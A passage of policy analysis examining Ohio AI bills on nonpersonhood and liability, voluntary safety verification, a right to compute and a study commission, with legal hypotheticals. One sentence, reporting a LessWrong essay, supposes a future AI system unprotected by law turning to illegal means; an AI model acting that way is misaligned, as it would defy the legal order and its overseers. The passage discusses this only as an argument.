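House Bill 469 covers AI systems in general, not only chatbots. Claggett, the committee's chairman, introduced it on 23 September 2025 to stop AI systems from becoming legal persons and to hold people and companies responsible for harm their systems cause. Its ban on marrying an AI got most of the attention, but its liability provisions make up much of the text and could change Ohio law the most.

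### What the twelve sections would do

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would add chapter 1357 to the Ohio Revised Code. It defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, that produces outputs through algorithms, rules "or other computational methods". Section 1357.02 declares all such systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law. Sentience usually means the capacity to feel, for example to feel pain. The section also denies these systems "any form of legal personhood" and rules out treating them as conscious or self-aware.

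Under the next three sections, an AI system could not be the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system. It could not be an officer, director or manager of a company, or fill a "similar role". It also could not own property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Any attempted marriage or appointment would be void.

The bill would assign property associated with an AI system to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Different companies often fill these roles, and the bill doesn't rank them. If a marketing firm writes a brochure with ChatGPT, for example, the firm operates the system and OpenAI developed it. Their contract would probably still decide who owns the brochure, but the bill should make that clear.

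Claggett has said that AI systems could not be employees or employers either, according to the February 2026 story that the Ohio House of Representatives republished. No section of the bill mentions employment, so a court would have to infer this from the bar on personhood.

Section 1357.06 makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm from the system, even if someone misused it. Developers and manufacturers could also be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. Under section 1357.08, an AI system cannot itself be liable.

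Other sections would require owners to supervise risky systems, and developers, manufacturers and owners to "prioritize safety mechanisms". Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone. After a death, a serious injury or major property damage, owners or developers would have to notify "the relevant authorities", which the bill does not name. The bill sets no fines for violating these duties and assigns no official to enforce them, so they would matter mainly as evidence in private lawsuits.

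*H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official summary, notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" as unanticipated behavior that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term elsewhere. This omission is unfortunate because people are most tempted to blame the AI when its behavior is unanticipated.

Sections 1357.02 and 1357.08 would rule out a company's claim that its AI software is itself the responsible party. More often, a company will argue that nobody at the company was careless, because nobody could have foreseen what the software did. Only section 1357.06 might defeat that argument, and its wording is unclear.

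### Who answers for a bad order or an injury

Suppose a restaurant supplier in Columbus uses an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own, to buy stock and steer a robotic forklift. The agent orders 10,000 cases of glasses instead of 1,000. A week later, it drives the forklift over a visiting truck driver's foot.

Under present law, the supplier would normally have to honor the order. In agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, an agent must be a person, so software counts as a tool of whoever uses it. Ohio's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also allows programs to form contracts even when no human has reviewed what they did. The supplier might get out of the order if the seller knew it was a mistake, but the same would be true if an employee had placed it.

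Air Canada tried a defense similar to the one that worries Claggett. Its website chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. The decision doesn't bind Ohio's courts, but it shows that a court can reject the defense without a statute denying AI personhood.

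House Bill 469 has no section on contracts made by software, so the supplier would still owe for the glasses. If the supplier had called its software agent a "purchasing manager", the bill might give it a new argument, that the appointment was void under section 1357.04 and so the order was void too. That argument should fail, because the agent's power to place orders never depended on its title.

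Liability for the injury is harder to settle. Under present law, the driver could sue the supplier for negligence. An employer is liable for an employee's carelessness on the job, but software is not an employee, so the driver would have to show that people at the supplier were careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the system. He could also sue the forklift's manufacturer under Ohio's product liability statute. That statute covers tangible property, so a company that sold the agent as separate software could argue that it had not sold a product.

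Section 1357.06 does not mention fault, so read literally, it would make the supplier pay even if the supplier had taken every reasonable precaution, which would be a large change. But section 1357.07 provides that a failure to supervise an AI system "may constitute negligence", and that provision would be almost pointless if owners had to pay anyway. A judge might therefore decide that section 1357.06 only identifies whom the driver can sue and leaves the ordinary rules of fault in place.

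The bill's definition of an "owner" also covers the agent's developer, because it includes anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. The developer might therefore be responsible for harm that no defect caused. Claggett doesn't seem to want this. He told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, "We're not gonna blame these companies" if their software is correct. Deleting the word "creates" would mostly solve the problem.

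The bill would probably help the driver in two other ways. It would apply "principles of product liability" to developers of AI systems, and its definition of AI includes software, so the developer would find it harder to argue that it had not sold a product. Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, says in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that some states are unsure whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and that settling the question would help everybody. But CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected to a similar provision in a Maryland bill, arguing that rules designed for physical defects don't suit software that generates different answers in different contexts.

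The bill could also make it easier to reach a parent company. Suppose the developer is a subsidiary with almost no money. Ohio courts let a plaintiff "pierce the corporate veil" and collect from the parent only if the parent completely controlled the subsidiary, used that control for fraud or a similarly unlawful act, and caused the loss by doing so. Under section 1357.11, the driver would need to prove one of three things: that someone deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield.

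| Event | Present Ohio law | House Bill 469 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent places a mistaken order | The supplier normally has to honor it | Same result |
| The forklift injures the driver although the supplier took reasonable care | The supplier probably owes nothing | The supplier pays on a literal reading, but the text is unclear |
| A defect in separately sold software causes the injury | The driver may have to prove that the developer was negligent | Product liability principles apply |
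| The developer is an underfunded subsidiary | The driver must meet every part of a strict test to reach the parent | Any one of three grounds is enough |

The personhood sections mostly restate existing law, but the liability sections could change who pays. The legislature's budget office expects no direct cost to the state, and its *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (Meeker, 2025) suggests that the bill might make liability cases easier for courts to decide. That seems optimistic unless legislators first settle whether an owner who was not at fault has to pay.

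The rules become stranger when the injured person is also the user. *Ohio House Bill 469*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, raises the question of whether a teenager who confides in a chatbot has "directed" it. If so, OpenAI could argue that Adam Raine was the responsible user in his own case. The essay concludes that the company would probably still be liable for inadequate safeguards, and the bill allows for such liability. Even so, legislators who are also considering House Bill 524 should not want to give chatbot companies this argument.

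### A company run by software

Denying personhood to software may achieve little if the software can control a company, which is already a legal person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in the 2010s that American company law makes this possible. His method relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose members can write most of its rules in an operating agreement.

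A founder sets up an LLC and signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder transfers money and the program to the company, then resigns as its only member. If Bayern is right, the company survives with no humans in it. It can own property, sign contracts and sue, all at the program's direction. The program thus gets most of the practical benefits of legal personhood without becoming a legal person.

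Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, reply that LLC statutes are written for companies under human control and that courts would not read them to allow an LLC without it. Under the uniform act that many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement could override that default, and two LLCs might also avoid it by owning each other. The idea remains largely untested in court.

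A related argument has come up in Idaho, which banned AI personhood in 2022. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the legal writer Linda Halsey wants the state to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI.

House Bill 469 would only partly block Bayern's method. Section 1357.04 would void an agreement that named software as the company's manager. In Bayern's method, the founder doesn't have to appoint the software, because the agreement binds the company to follow the software's output. A court could well decide that this gives the software a "similar role", but the bill doesn't explain what would then happen to a company with nobody left to run it.

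The property ban would not help, because the company would own the assets. The bill's definition of a "person" includes any entity with legal personhood, so the company could itself be the person responsible for the software. A victim could sue the company and collect from its funds. If the funds ran out, the victim could try to hold the founder liable, either as the system's creator or for having used the company to deflect liability. The bill would therefore do more to make someone liable for injuries than to prevent the arrangement.

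The bill would be even weaker against companies from other states. Courts usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to decide who may run it, and since 2021 Wyoming has let some LLCs use software in their management. According to the LessWrong essay, Ohio probably could not refuse to recognize another state's company because it had an AI director. For Ohio companies, at least, requiring every LLC to have a human somewhere in its chain of ownership would be a more direct solution.

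The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* raises the opposite concern, that the bill would discourage experiments with decentralized governance and with smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically. Section 1357.04 could affect some of these experiments. A rule about human ownership would leave more room for them while keeping a person in charge.

### The three hearings

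Claggett told Evans after a November hearing that he wanted courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". He told Fox News that he wanted a legal framework in place before "bad actors" could exploit loopholes.

After the comedian Stephen Colbert mocked the marriage ban on *The Late Show*, Claggett responded by showing reporters a post about a Japanese woman who had just married an AI boyfriend. That ceremony had no legal force in Japan, and Ohioans already cannot get a license to marry an AI. Claggett's more serious concern is that an AI spouse could hold a power of attorney or make medical and financial decisions for a human. But people can give a power of attorney to someone they are not married to, and the bill never mentions powers of attorney. The general bar on personhood would do more to address his concern than the marriage ban.

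The two supporters at the second hearing focused on responsibility. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the bill would close a "dangerous loophole" that could let a corporation deploy an AI agent and then disclaim responsibility for the harm it did. John Crisp, founder of the Toledo company FalconForge AI, asked for mandatory audit trails so that a court could see which human had made which decision, when, and on what data, The Blade reported. The bill does not include such a requirement. Audit trails would help the truck driver more than a declaration about sentience, because he would need to prove what people at the supplier had done.

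David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI companies, was the only opponent at the third hearing, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page. TechNet argued that the bill's definition of AI could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software" and that its liability rules posed "an existential risk" for developers. It said product liability law already covered negligent or defective design.

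Cory Scott, who heads the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University, broadly supported the bill but shared the concern about its definition, which he noted would include spellcheck and GPS navigation. This breadth matters much more for liability than for personhood, because it would subject ordinary business software to the duties of supervision and safety, and perhaps to liability without fault.

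Scott disagreed with TechNet about present law, saying that product liability generally doesn't cover software because software is not tangible property. Each is partly right, since software built into a forklift is part of a product, but the same program sold as an online service may not count as a product. Scott conceded that extending product liability to software would be a "significant burden" for any software company, and he asked for an exemption for open-source developers, who publish their code for others to use and change. He also thought a requirement to prioritize safety was too abstract, and proposed that companies disclose how they had modeled risk during development.

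Claggett said amendments were coming and that he would start with the definition of AI. None has appeared, and the Ohio Legislature still lists the version he introduced as current.

### Personhood laws in other states

Other states have already denied personhood to AI, but Ohio's bill goes further than their laws. Idaho's statute, which *Idaho Legislation* reproduces, is two sentences long. It denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, and protects the status of companies and other entities that the state recognized before July 2022. Liebman's account of the Idaho debate suggests that AI was a side issue. The sponsor, Rep. Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

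The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any "governmental entity" to grant or recognize legal personhood in 11 categories, from AI to weather. That term includes courts, which led the Nonhuman Rights Project to sue. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to Tony Rost's essay in The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

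North Dakota's bill began as a ban on AI personhood, but legislators removed the ban before passing it and left only a general definition of "person". Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, counts the state among those with a ban, which Liebman shows is misleading. Tennessee's bill had become law in April 2026, after votes that FastDemocracy records as 93–2 and 26–6, but Rost listed it as pending.

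| State | Status | Effect on AI | Declares AI nonsentient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | No personhood | No |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | General definition of "person", with no ban | No |
| Utah | Law since May 2024 | No government body may grant or recognize personhood | No |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" in the state code excludes AI, software and machines | No |
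| Missouri | Bill, pending in June 2026 | No personhood, marriage, company roles or property | Yes |
| Ohio | Bill in committee | As in Missouri, with detailed liability rules | Yes |

Oklahoma came close to joining the list. Its House passed a bill denying AI personhood 94–2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after 21 April. In June the bill's sponsor, Rep. Cody Maynard, talked about reviving some of his AI proposals in a later session, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). His reasons were much like Claggett's; he told SAN he wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI.

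Tennessee's sponsors had other worries, citing robots appointed as chief executives and attempts to run chatbots for public office (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). Their law changes a definition and creates no liability rules, so it can't show how Ohio's bill would work.

### Whether a statute should settle sentience

Claggett defends the declaration on religious grounds. He told Evans that humans are made in the image of God and that synthetic intelligence is fundamentally different, however well people develop it. He wants to define what will "forever and always be non-sentient". A secular argument for a firm rule is that judges would not have to hear experts argue about machine consciousness before deciding who pays for an injury, and companies could not delay a case with claims about their products' inner lives.

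Most of the critics accept the practical aim. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, who direct a research group on technology and citizenship, agree that people should not be able to marry chatbots and that today's systems are unlikely to be sentient. In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), they object that whether a machine can have feelings is a question of fact, which a legislature can't settle by voting. They compare AI with animals, since the law stops people from marrying dogs without needing to declare that dogs feel nothing.

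They also warn that the bill might prevent a veteran with an AI-controlled artificial limb from marrying. This is much less convincing, because the bill denies personhood to the AI system, and the veteran would remain a natural person.

Rost considers the declaration probably correct for current systems, because he regards none of them as a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but he is concerned about future ones. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. These estimates are guesses about a question with no agreed test, but they are hard to reconcile with a declaration that applies "forever" to all AI systems.

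Rost also fears that officials would treat the matter as closed and stop supporting research. He compares the bill to the 1996 Dickey Amendment, which didn't ban research on gun violence but was followed by a collapse in federal funding for it. The comparison is weak, as he partly admits, because the amendment restricted a federal agency's funds, whereas House Bill 469 doesn't address research funding, and little of the world's research on AI consciousness depends on the State of Ohio.

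The LessWrong essay makes the moral objection more directly. If a future system could suffer, the bill would leave it unprotected and unable to ask a court for relief, and a capable system in that position might turn to illegal means. AI systems already have no right to sue, but the declaration would add an official finding that there was nothing to protect, which opponents of a later welfare law could cite.

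A later General Assembly could repeal the declaration by a simple majority in each chamber, though, so Rost is wrong that such laws settle the question permanently. The risk is that nobody would get around to it. Rost suggests a ten-year sunset clause, under which the law would lapse unless legislators renewed it, or an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. If Ohio chose a sunset, it should apply only to the declaration, because an injured person's right to compensation shouldn't expire with it.

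Scott proposed replacing "sentience" with "consciousness" because animals are sentient but nobody treats them as rational decision-makers. The bill already denies that AI systems have either, and consciousness is no easier to test for. Removing both terms would be simpler. The LessWrong essay describes a search of Ohio and federal law that found no relevant rule that depends on either term, and nothing else in House Bill 469 depends on them. Without the two terms, the bill would still prevent an AI system from marrying, owning property or taking the blame for a company.

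## Voluntary safety checks, a right to compute and a study commission

House Bill 628, which Ty Mathews introduced on 11 December 2025, would make it harder to sue AI companies that have let a private organization check their systems. House Bill 469 would make it easier to hold AI companies responsible for injuries. Both bills are in Claggett's committee, and neither refers to the other.

### How verification would work

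The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would let the attorney general license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check AI models and applications for risks of personal injury and property damage. The bill would not require organizations to apply for a license or AI companies to seek verification, according to the official summary, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026).

An organization that wants a license would first choose the risks it will check for, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. It would then propose an "acceptable" level of protection, with measurements, targets and sources of data. Its plan would also have to explain what companies must do before and after release, how the organization would test them, and when it would order corrections or withdraw approval. Each applicant, rather than the state, would write its own safety standard, and the attorney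 general would decide whether it was good enough.

To grant the license, the attorney general must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. If the plan is adequate for only some of the risks, the license covers only those. It can also be limited to a single market segment, such as medical software. The attorney general could delegate these decisions to a new AI Safety Advisory Council. Its members could not own shares in AI companies except through funds, and could not work for a verifier or an AI company for a year after leaving. The bill has no such waiting period for verifiers' staff, though the attorney general's rules on conflicts of interest could add one.

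The verifier's plan would determine what a company submits, but every plan must include some things. The company would report incidents, risks it detected and important changes to its system, including any from further training after approval. The verifier would review the company's AI policies, staff training and whistleblower protections. It could also bring in outside specialists for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

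The verifier must withdraw its approval if the company fails to meet the verifier's requirements, cooperate with monitoring or make the corrections ordered. It must also withdraw approval if the company breaks its own AI policies, which has the awkward side effect that a company with ambitious policies would have more ways to lose approval than one with vague policies.

Verifiers face a harsher rule. The attorney general must revoke a verifier's license if a system it approved "causes a material harm" of the kind it was supposed to prevent, even if the verifier did nothing wrong. The other grounds for revocation are a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods. The attorney general may first offer a chance to fix the problem if the public interest requires it. The scheme suits narrower products better than chatbots with hundreds of millions of users,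 which are almost certain to cause some harm. A verifier that approved such a chatbot could not keep its license for long unless the attorney general routinely offered that chance.

Verifiers could change their tests as soon as they notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. This would help verifiers keep up with the technology, but it could also let a weakened test stay in use for half a year. Companies that passed the weakened test would apparently have the same protection in court as other verified companies.

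Murphy (2026), in *H.B. 628 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expects license fees to cover some or all of the program's cost, but the attorney general's office would have to start the program before it could issue licenses and collect the fees.

### One lawsuit, with and without the presumption

In return for verification, the company would get a rebuttable presumption that it was not liable, which a court would accept until the other side proved otherwise.

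Suppose a woman in Dayton uses an app that reads pill bottle labels from photographs. The app misreads 1.0 mg as 10 mg, so she takes ten tablets of a blood thinner instead of one. She spends a week in the hospital with internal bleeding and sues the developer for negligence.

If nobody has verified the app, she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her injury. She has to persuade the jury only that each of these is more likely than not. Her best evidence might be an internal test in which the app misread one label in 500, and expert testimony that a careful developer would have made the app ask users to confirm the dose.

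The developer can invoke the presumption by showing that the app had a licensed verifier's approval at the time of the injury, that the verifier's license and the approval both covered dosing errors, and that the app belonged to the market segment named in the license, if there was one.

The woman would then need "clear and convincing evidence", which in Ohio means enough to produce a firm belief. She would have to prove that the developer did at least one of the following:

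- acted recklessly or deliberately
- obtained approval by misleading the verifier
- broke a promise to the verifier
- failed to meet a condition of the approval
- withheld a newly found risk or other required information
- failed to make a correction that the verifier had ordered

She would also have to prove, to the same standard, that this conduct was a proximate cause of her injury, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. The listed conduct does not include ordinary carelessness. If she overcame the presumption, she would still have to prove negligence, although much of the evidence would be the same.

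| What the developer did | If the app is not verified | If the app is verified for dosing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Told the verifier about the error rate, which the verifier accepted | She wins if the jury finds the developer careless | She probably loses unless the developer was reckless |
| Never ran the test that would have revealed the fault | She wins if a careful developer would have run it | She probably loses unless the verifier had required the test |
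| Found the fault after approval and told nobody | She has a strong case | She can win, but must prove that the silence helped cause her injury |

Even the developer's silence would be hard to use against the developer, because she would have to convince the court that the verifier would have acted before she took the tablets if it had known. The verifier might be a reluctant witness, since it could lose its license by admitting that the app had harmed her.

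She would also need to know what the developer had told the verifier. Verifiers would send annual reports to state officials, and the advisory council would publish redacted versions on the attorney general's website. But the reports would give only combined test results, and verifiers could black out anything they believed in good faith to be commercially sensitive. She would therefore have to demand the records during the lawsuit. The bill makes verifiers keep the documents behind each annual report for ten years, but those documents may not include every record of her app's approval. Murphy expects that the presumption could reduce the number of lawsuits or get them dismissed sooner. If a judge dismissed her case early enough, she might never see the records.

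Defendants other than the company that sought verification can also use the presumption. If a clinic had given her the app and she sued the clinic, the clinic could use it. She could rebut it only by proving misconduct by "the defendant", so proof that the developer lied to the verifier would not help her against the clinic. She could still sue the developer, unless it had gone out of business.

The presumption in House Bill 628 covers only personal injury and property damage, so it would not protect a company from a discrimination claim or from the civil penalties in House Bill 524. The bill doesn't mention wrongful death, which Ohio treats as a separate claim, so a court would have to decide whether a dead user's family faced the same barrier. The bill also needs a rule for what happens if House Bill 469 passes, because on a literal reading House Bill 469 makes an AI system's owner pay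 regardless of fault, while House Bill 628 presumes that the same owner owes nothing.

### The March testimony

The committee held three hearings on the bill in two weeks. Mathews presented it on 3 March 2026, and five supporters followed on 11 March, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. Lauren Wilson spoke for Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model in several states. She called verification a "green check" for products that had met a higher standard, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), an AI-generated summary. She expected public schools and health-care buyers to be among the first to look for the check. When the chair asked whether verification was the only solution, she said it was one of several and was most useful where a system could physically hurt someone.

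Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University who helped develop the theory behind such schemes, also registered her support. In a 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*, she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. House Bill 628 keeps the licensing but drops the requirement. A company that dislikes every verifier's standards can do without one, and the companies that most need checking may be the least likely to apply.

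The other supporters were Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, Justin Barnes of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, and Greg Allen of the Wadhwani AI Center, a research group in Washington. The Chamber represents businesses that could use the new defense. The Alliance's support is more surprising because it had backed House Bill 469 to stop companies from disclaiming responsibility for their AI agents. The two positions are compatible if verification prevents enough injuries to make up for the lawsuits that injured people would lose.

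Nobody registered as an opponent. Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, the only witness on 17 March, appeared as an interested party. He favored "soft law", meaning voluntary standards for companies, and warned that statutes can quickly become outdated, according to Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance* (2026). That summary is also AI-generated and misspells his name. Kolas also suggested using existing standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Rep. Ron Ferguson asked about combining the bill with a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies temporarily test products under lighter rules, and Kolas liked the idea.

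The chair asked Kolas to work with Mathews' office on possible changes to the text. The Ohio House lists no later hearing, and the bill is still in committee without a vote.

### Would the checkers be strict, and would the scheme stay voluntary?

Rep. Steve Demetriou, a Republican, told Kolas that all the big technology companies wanted the bill, and that it felt a bit like "the foxes running the hen house". Kolas acknowledged that market incentives were a concern but said statutory requirements would probably cost more and drive smaller companies out of the market. That may be true, but it doesn't address Demetriou's concern that large companies would shape the standards to suit themselves, which they could do even while small companies struggled to pay for verification.

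The bill doesn't specify who would pay the verifiers, but the companies that want approval are the obvious customers. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the attorney general would have to write rules on conflicts of interest. The bill itself would not stop a company from choosing the most lenient verifier.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, gives good reason to worry about this. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Ohio could copy the method by having the attorney general assign verifiers and retest a sample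 of approved systems. The bill lets the attorney general spend license fees on auditing verifiers, but it does not set how frequent or thorough those audits must be.

Supporters rely instead on the threat of losing the license. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, has argued that verifiers in a competitive market would be "accountable for real-world outcomes", in comments Fathom published in support of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would license verifiers for catastrophic risks. The threat should work reasonably well for common injuries that are easy to trace, but much less well for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could collect fees for years before one happened.

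Kolas was more concerned that verification might stop being voluntary. He said customers could demand it in contracts, insurers could reward it, and an industry could come to expect it. Wilson presented the same process as a benefit in her prediction about schools and health-care buyers. She also did so in her comparison with Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company, since federal workplace rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to have a recognized laboratory's approval.

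A school is sensible to want proof that a chatbot is safe before buying it, and Ohio has no good reason to prevent this. In court, however, an injured person could argue that a careful company would have had its product verified, and a jury might agree even though the bill makes verification optional. If legislators want the scheme to stay voluntary, they should state that lack of verification is not evidence of negligence.

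The objection that the presumption would shield careless companies is harder to answer. Wilson replied that verified products would have met a heightened standard. That would justify the presumption if verifiers demanded more than juries do, but the bill doesn't require them to. Kolas similarly told the committee that the presumption "is only as good as what it's protecting". A milder version would let a jury treat verification as evidence of care and weigh it against the other evidence. Companies would still have a reason to apply, and the woman in Dayton would not lose merely because the verifier had accepted too many errors.

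Connecticut may have chosen something closer to this. In 2026 its legislature passed a voluntary scheme that gives verified companies a seal of approval and "evidentiary support" in lawsuits, according to a press release from Fathom. That support sounds weaker than Ohio's presumption, but a press release is not reliable evidence of how a court would apply it.

Virginia was more cautious. In February a subcommittee backed a version that would have directed the state's technology agency to oversee a market of verifiers (Citizen Portal, *Subcommittee backs substitute for HB 7 97 to create voluntary AI verification*, 2026). The law that Gov. Abigail Spanberger signed by mid-April only directs a legislative commission to evaluate the idea. It passed 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026), which celebrated it as the country's first IVO law.

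### House Bill 392 and the right to compute

House Bill 392, the Ohio Right to Compute Act, would restrict regulators rather than companies. The Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392* would forbid state agencies and local governments to restrict how people lawfully use, develop or own a "computational resource" unless the restriction serves a "compelling governmental interest" and is "narrowly tailored" to it. Despite the bill's name, its text doesn't declare a right to anything. Few laws survive this kind of test, and House Bill 524 could face nearly the same one in a free-speech challenge.

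A computational resource is any system, software, network or device that can process data, including AI systems, phones and data centers. If a city banned landlords from using AI to screen tenants, for example, a landlord could challenge the ban under the bill. The city would have to show that it was protecting the public from serious harm and that no narrower rule would be enough.

The bill exempts the General Assembly, which could still pass House Bill 524 or any other AI law. Legislators would not have to weigh the burdens of new regulation, although *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute*, testimony from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises such bills for making state legislatures do so. An agency that enforced a new AI law might face a challenge, but the bill protects only "lawful" uses, which would not include a use the legislature had banned.

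The practical effect would therefore fall mostly on agencies that write their own rules and on cities, counties and townships. It may matter most for data centers. The original bill counted "preventing and remediating" public nuisances from data centers as a compelling interest, according to Fleeson's *H.B. 392 Bill Analysis* (2025), but the committee's version keeps only "remediating". A township that wanted to limit noise before a data center opened would have a weaker case than under the original bill, though it could argue that the list of interests is not exhaustive. The bill's only registered opponent was Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group.

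The committee also added an exception that lets public bodies set rules for their own employees' use of AI. Without it, a city that told its staff not to put residents' records into ChatGPT might have had to defend the rule in court.

Other listed interests include preventing fraud, keeping critical infrastructure running, and protecting minors and vulnerable people from harmful AI-generated content. The Reason Foundation called the bill "an excellent first start" but thought the exception for AI-generated content would still let regulators burden developers. A letter about the bill, posted online by the Mackinac Center, warned that a loose definition could justify "wide-ranging restrictions" in the name of safety, and recommended Montana's 2025 law as a model. Montana's definition requires that no less restrictive means would work. The committee borrowed a few of its words about protecting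 the public, but not that requirement.

The bill's one new requirement is that anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a railroad or a city's electric utility, adopt a risk management policy before deployment or within a "reasonable period" afterward. The policy must follow federal regulations and either NIST's framework for AI risks or another recognized standard. (The bill names an international "4200 standard", apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001.) Fleeson read the original text as requiring operators to follow both NIST's framework and another standard. The bill exempts cybersecurity tools and systems that only carry out decisions a human has already made.

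This duty is light, since an operator would not have to file its policy with anyone and the bill provides no inspections or penalties. But Cape (2025) points out in *H.B. 392 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* that public bodies that use AI to control such facilities would also have to pay for policies.

The main argument for the bill is that it would give businesses certainty. Prabhakar (2025) made this case for the Buckeye Institute in *A smart AI rule to run in the AI race*, saying that Ohio must reassure investors if it wants to compete with Silicon Valley and Northern Virginia. Rules that differ from city to city would be a nuisance for a small software company, but a test that judges apply case by case provides less certainty than a statute listing what cities may and may not regulate.

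Much of the language comes from outside Ohio. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a group of mostly conservative state legislators, uses a similar test and adds that a restriction must be "demonstrably necessary". New Hampshire's House passed a right-to-compute bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026).

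The Ohio Right to Compute Act is slightly further along than House Bill 628. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) dates the committee's favorable report to 10 June 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives listed no floor vote by August, and its committee page listed no Senate committee in late November.

### House Bill 663 and the case for studying first

House Bill 663 would create a 15-member commission to study AI. Its sponsors are Christine Cockley, the Democratic sponsor of House Bill 524, and Tex Fischer, a Republican sponsor of House Bill 392. They disagree about how much to regulate companies, or at least emphasize different risks, but both can support a study. The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026.

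The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 663* would require the commission to review how state and local governments use and regulate AI, and to recommend a "comprehensive regulatory framework" by 31 December 2028. The commission's unpaid members would meet at least quarterly, and it would dissolve the day after its report was due. Members would include four legislators, a university expert, someone from the AI industry and one consumer representative. Although the state's most prominent AI bill is about suicide, no seat is reserved for a mental health specialist.

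The governor and the governor's department heads would fill 11 of the 15 seats, including both co-chair seats. The next governor is a Democrat, and a Republican legislature may not want to give the new administration that much influence over a future AI law.

Whether studying first makes sense depends on the bill. Nobody knows whether private verifiers would be strict or whether companies would volunteer, so Virginia's decision to evaluate the idea before building a market is defensible. House Bill 524's main defects, by contrast, are undefined words and a missing intent requirement, which a few legislators with a good drafting attorney could fix in weeks. Legislative leaders have also called for more study, but a two-year commission would mostly delay that bill.

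The commission's report could arrive on the last day of the 2027–28 General Assembly, so legislators might not introduce bills based on it until 2029. The AI models of 2026 would be long out of date by then. The commission could partly avoid this problem because the bill lets it hold hearings on pending legislation and advise legislators in the meantime. An interim report after one year would help more, but the bill doesn't require one.

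The bill requires the commission to hold its first meeting by 30 January 2027, but an ordinary law signed in December 2026 would not take effect until March 2027. Legislators would have to change the date or pass the bill as an emergency measure.

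## Deepfakes, labels on AI content and AI-generated child abuse images

House Bill 185, Senate Bill 163 and House Bill 786 mostly target people who use AI to make false or abusive images, not the companies that supply the AI. House Bill 185 would give Ohioans more control over the use of their faces and voices. Senate Bill 163 combines labels for AI content with new crimes, including a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI-CSAM). House Bill 786 deals only with AI-CSAM.

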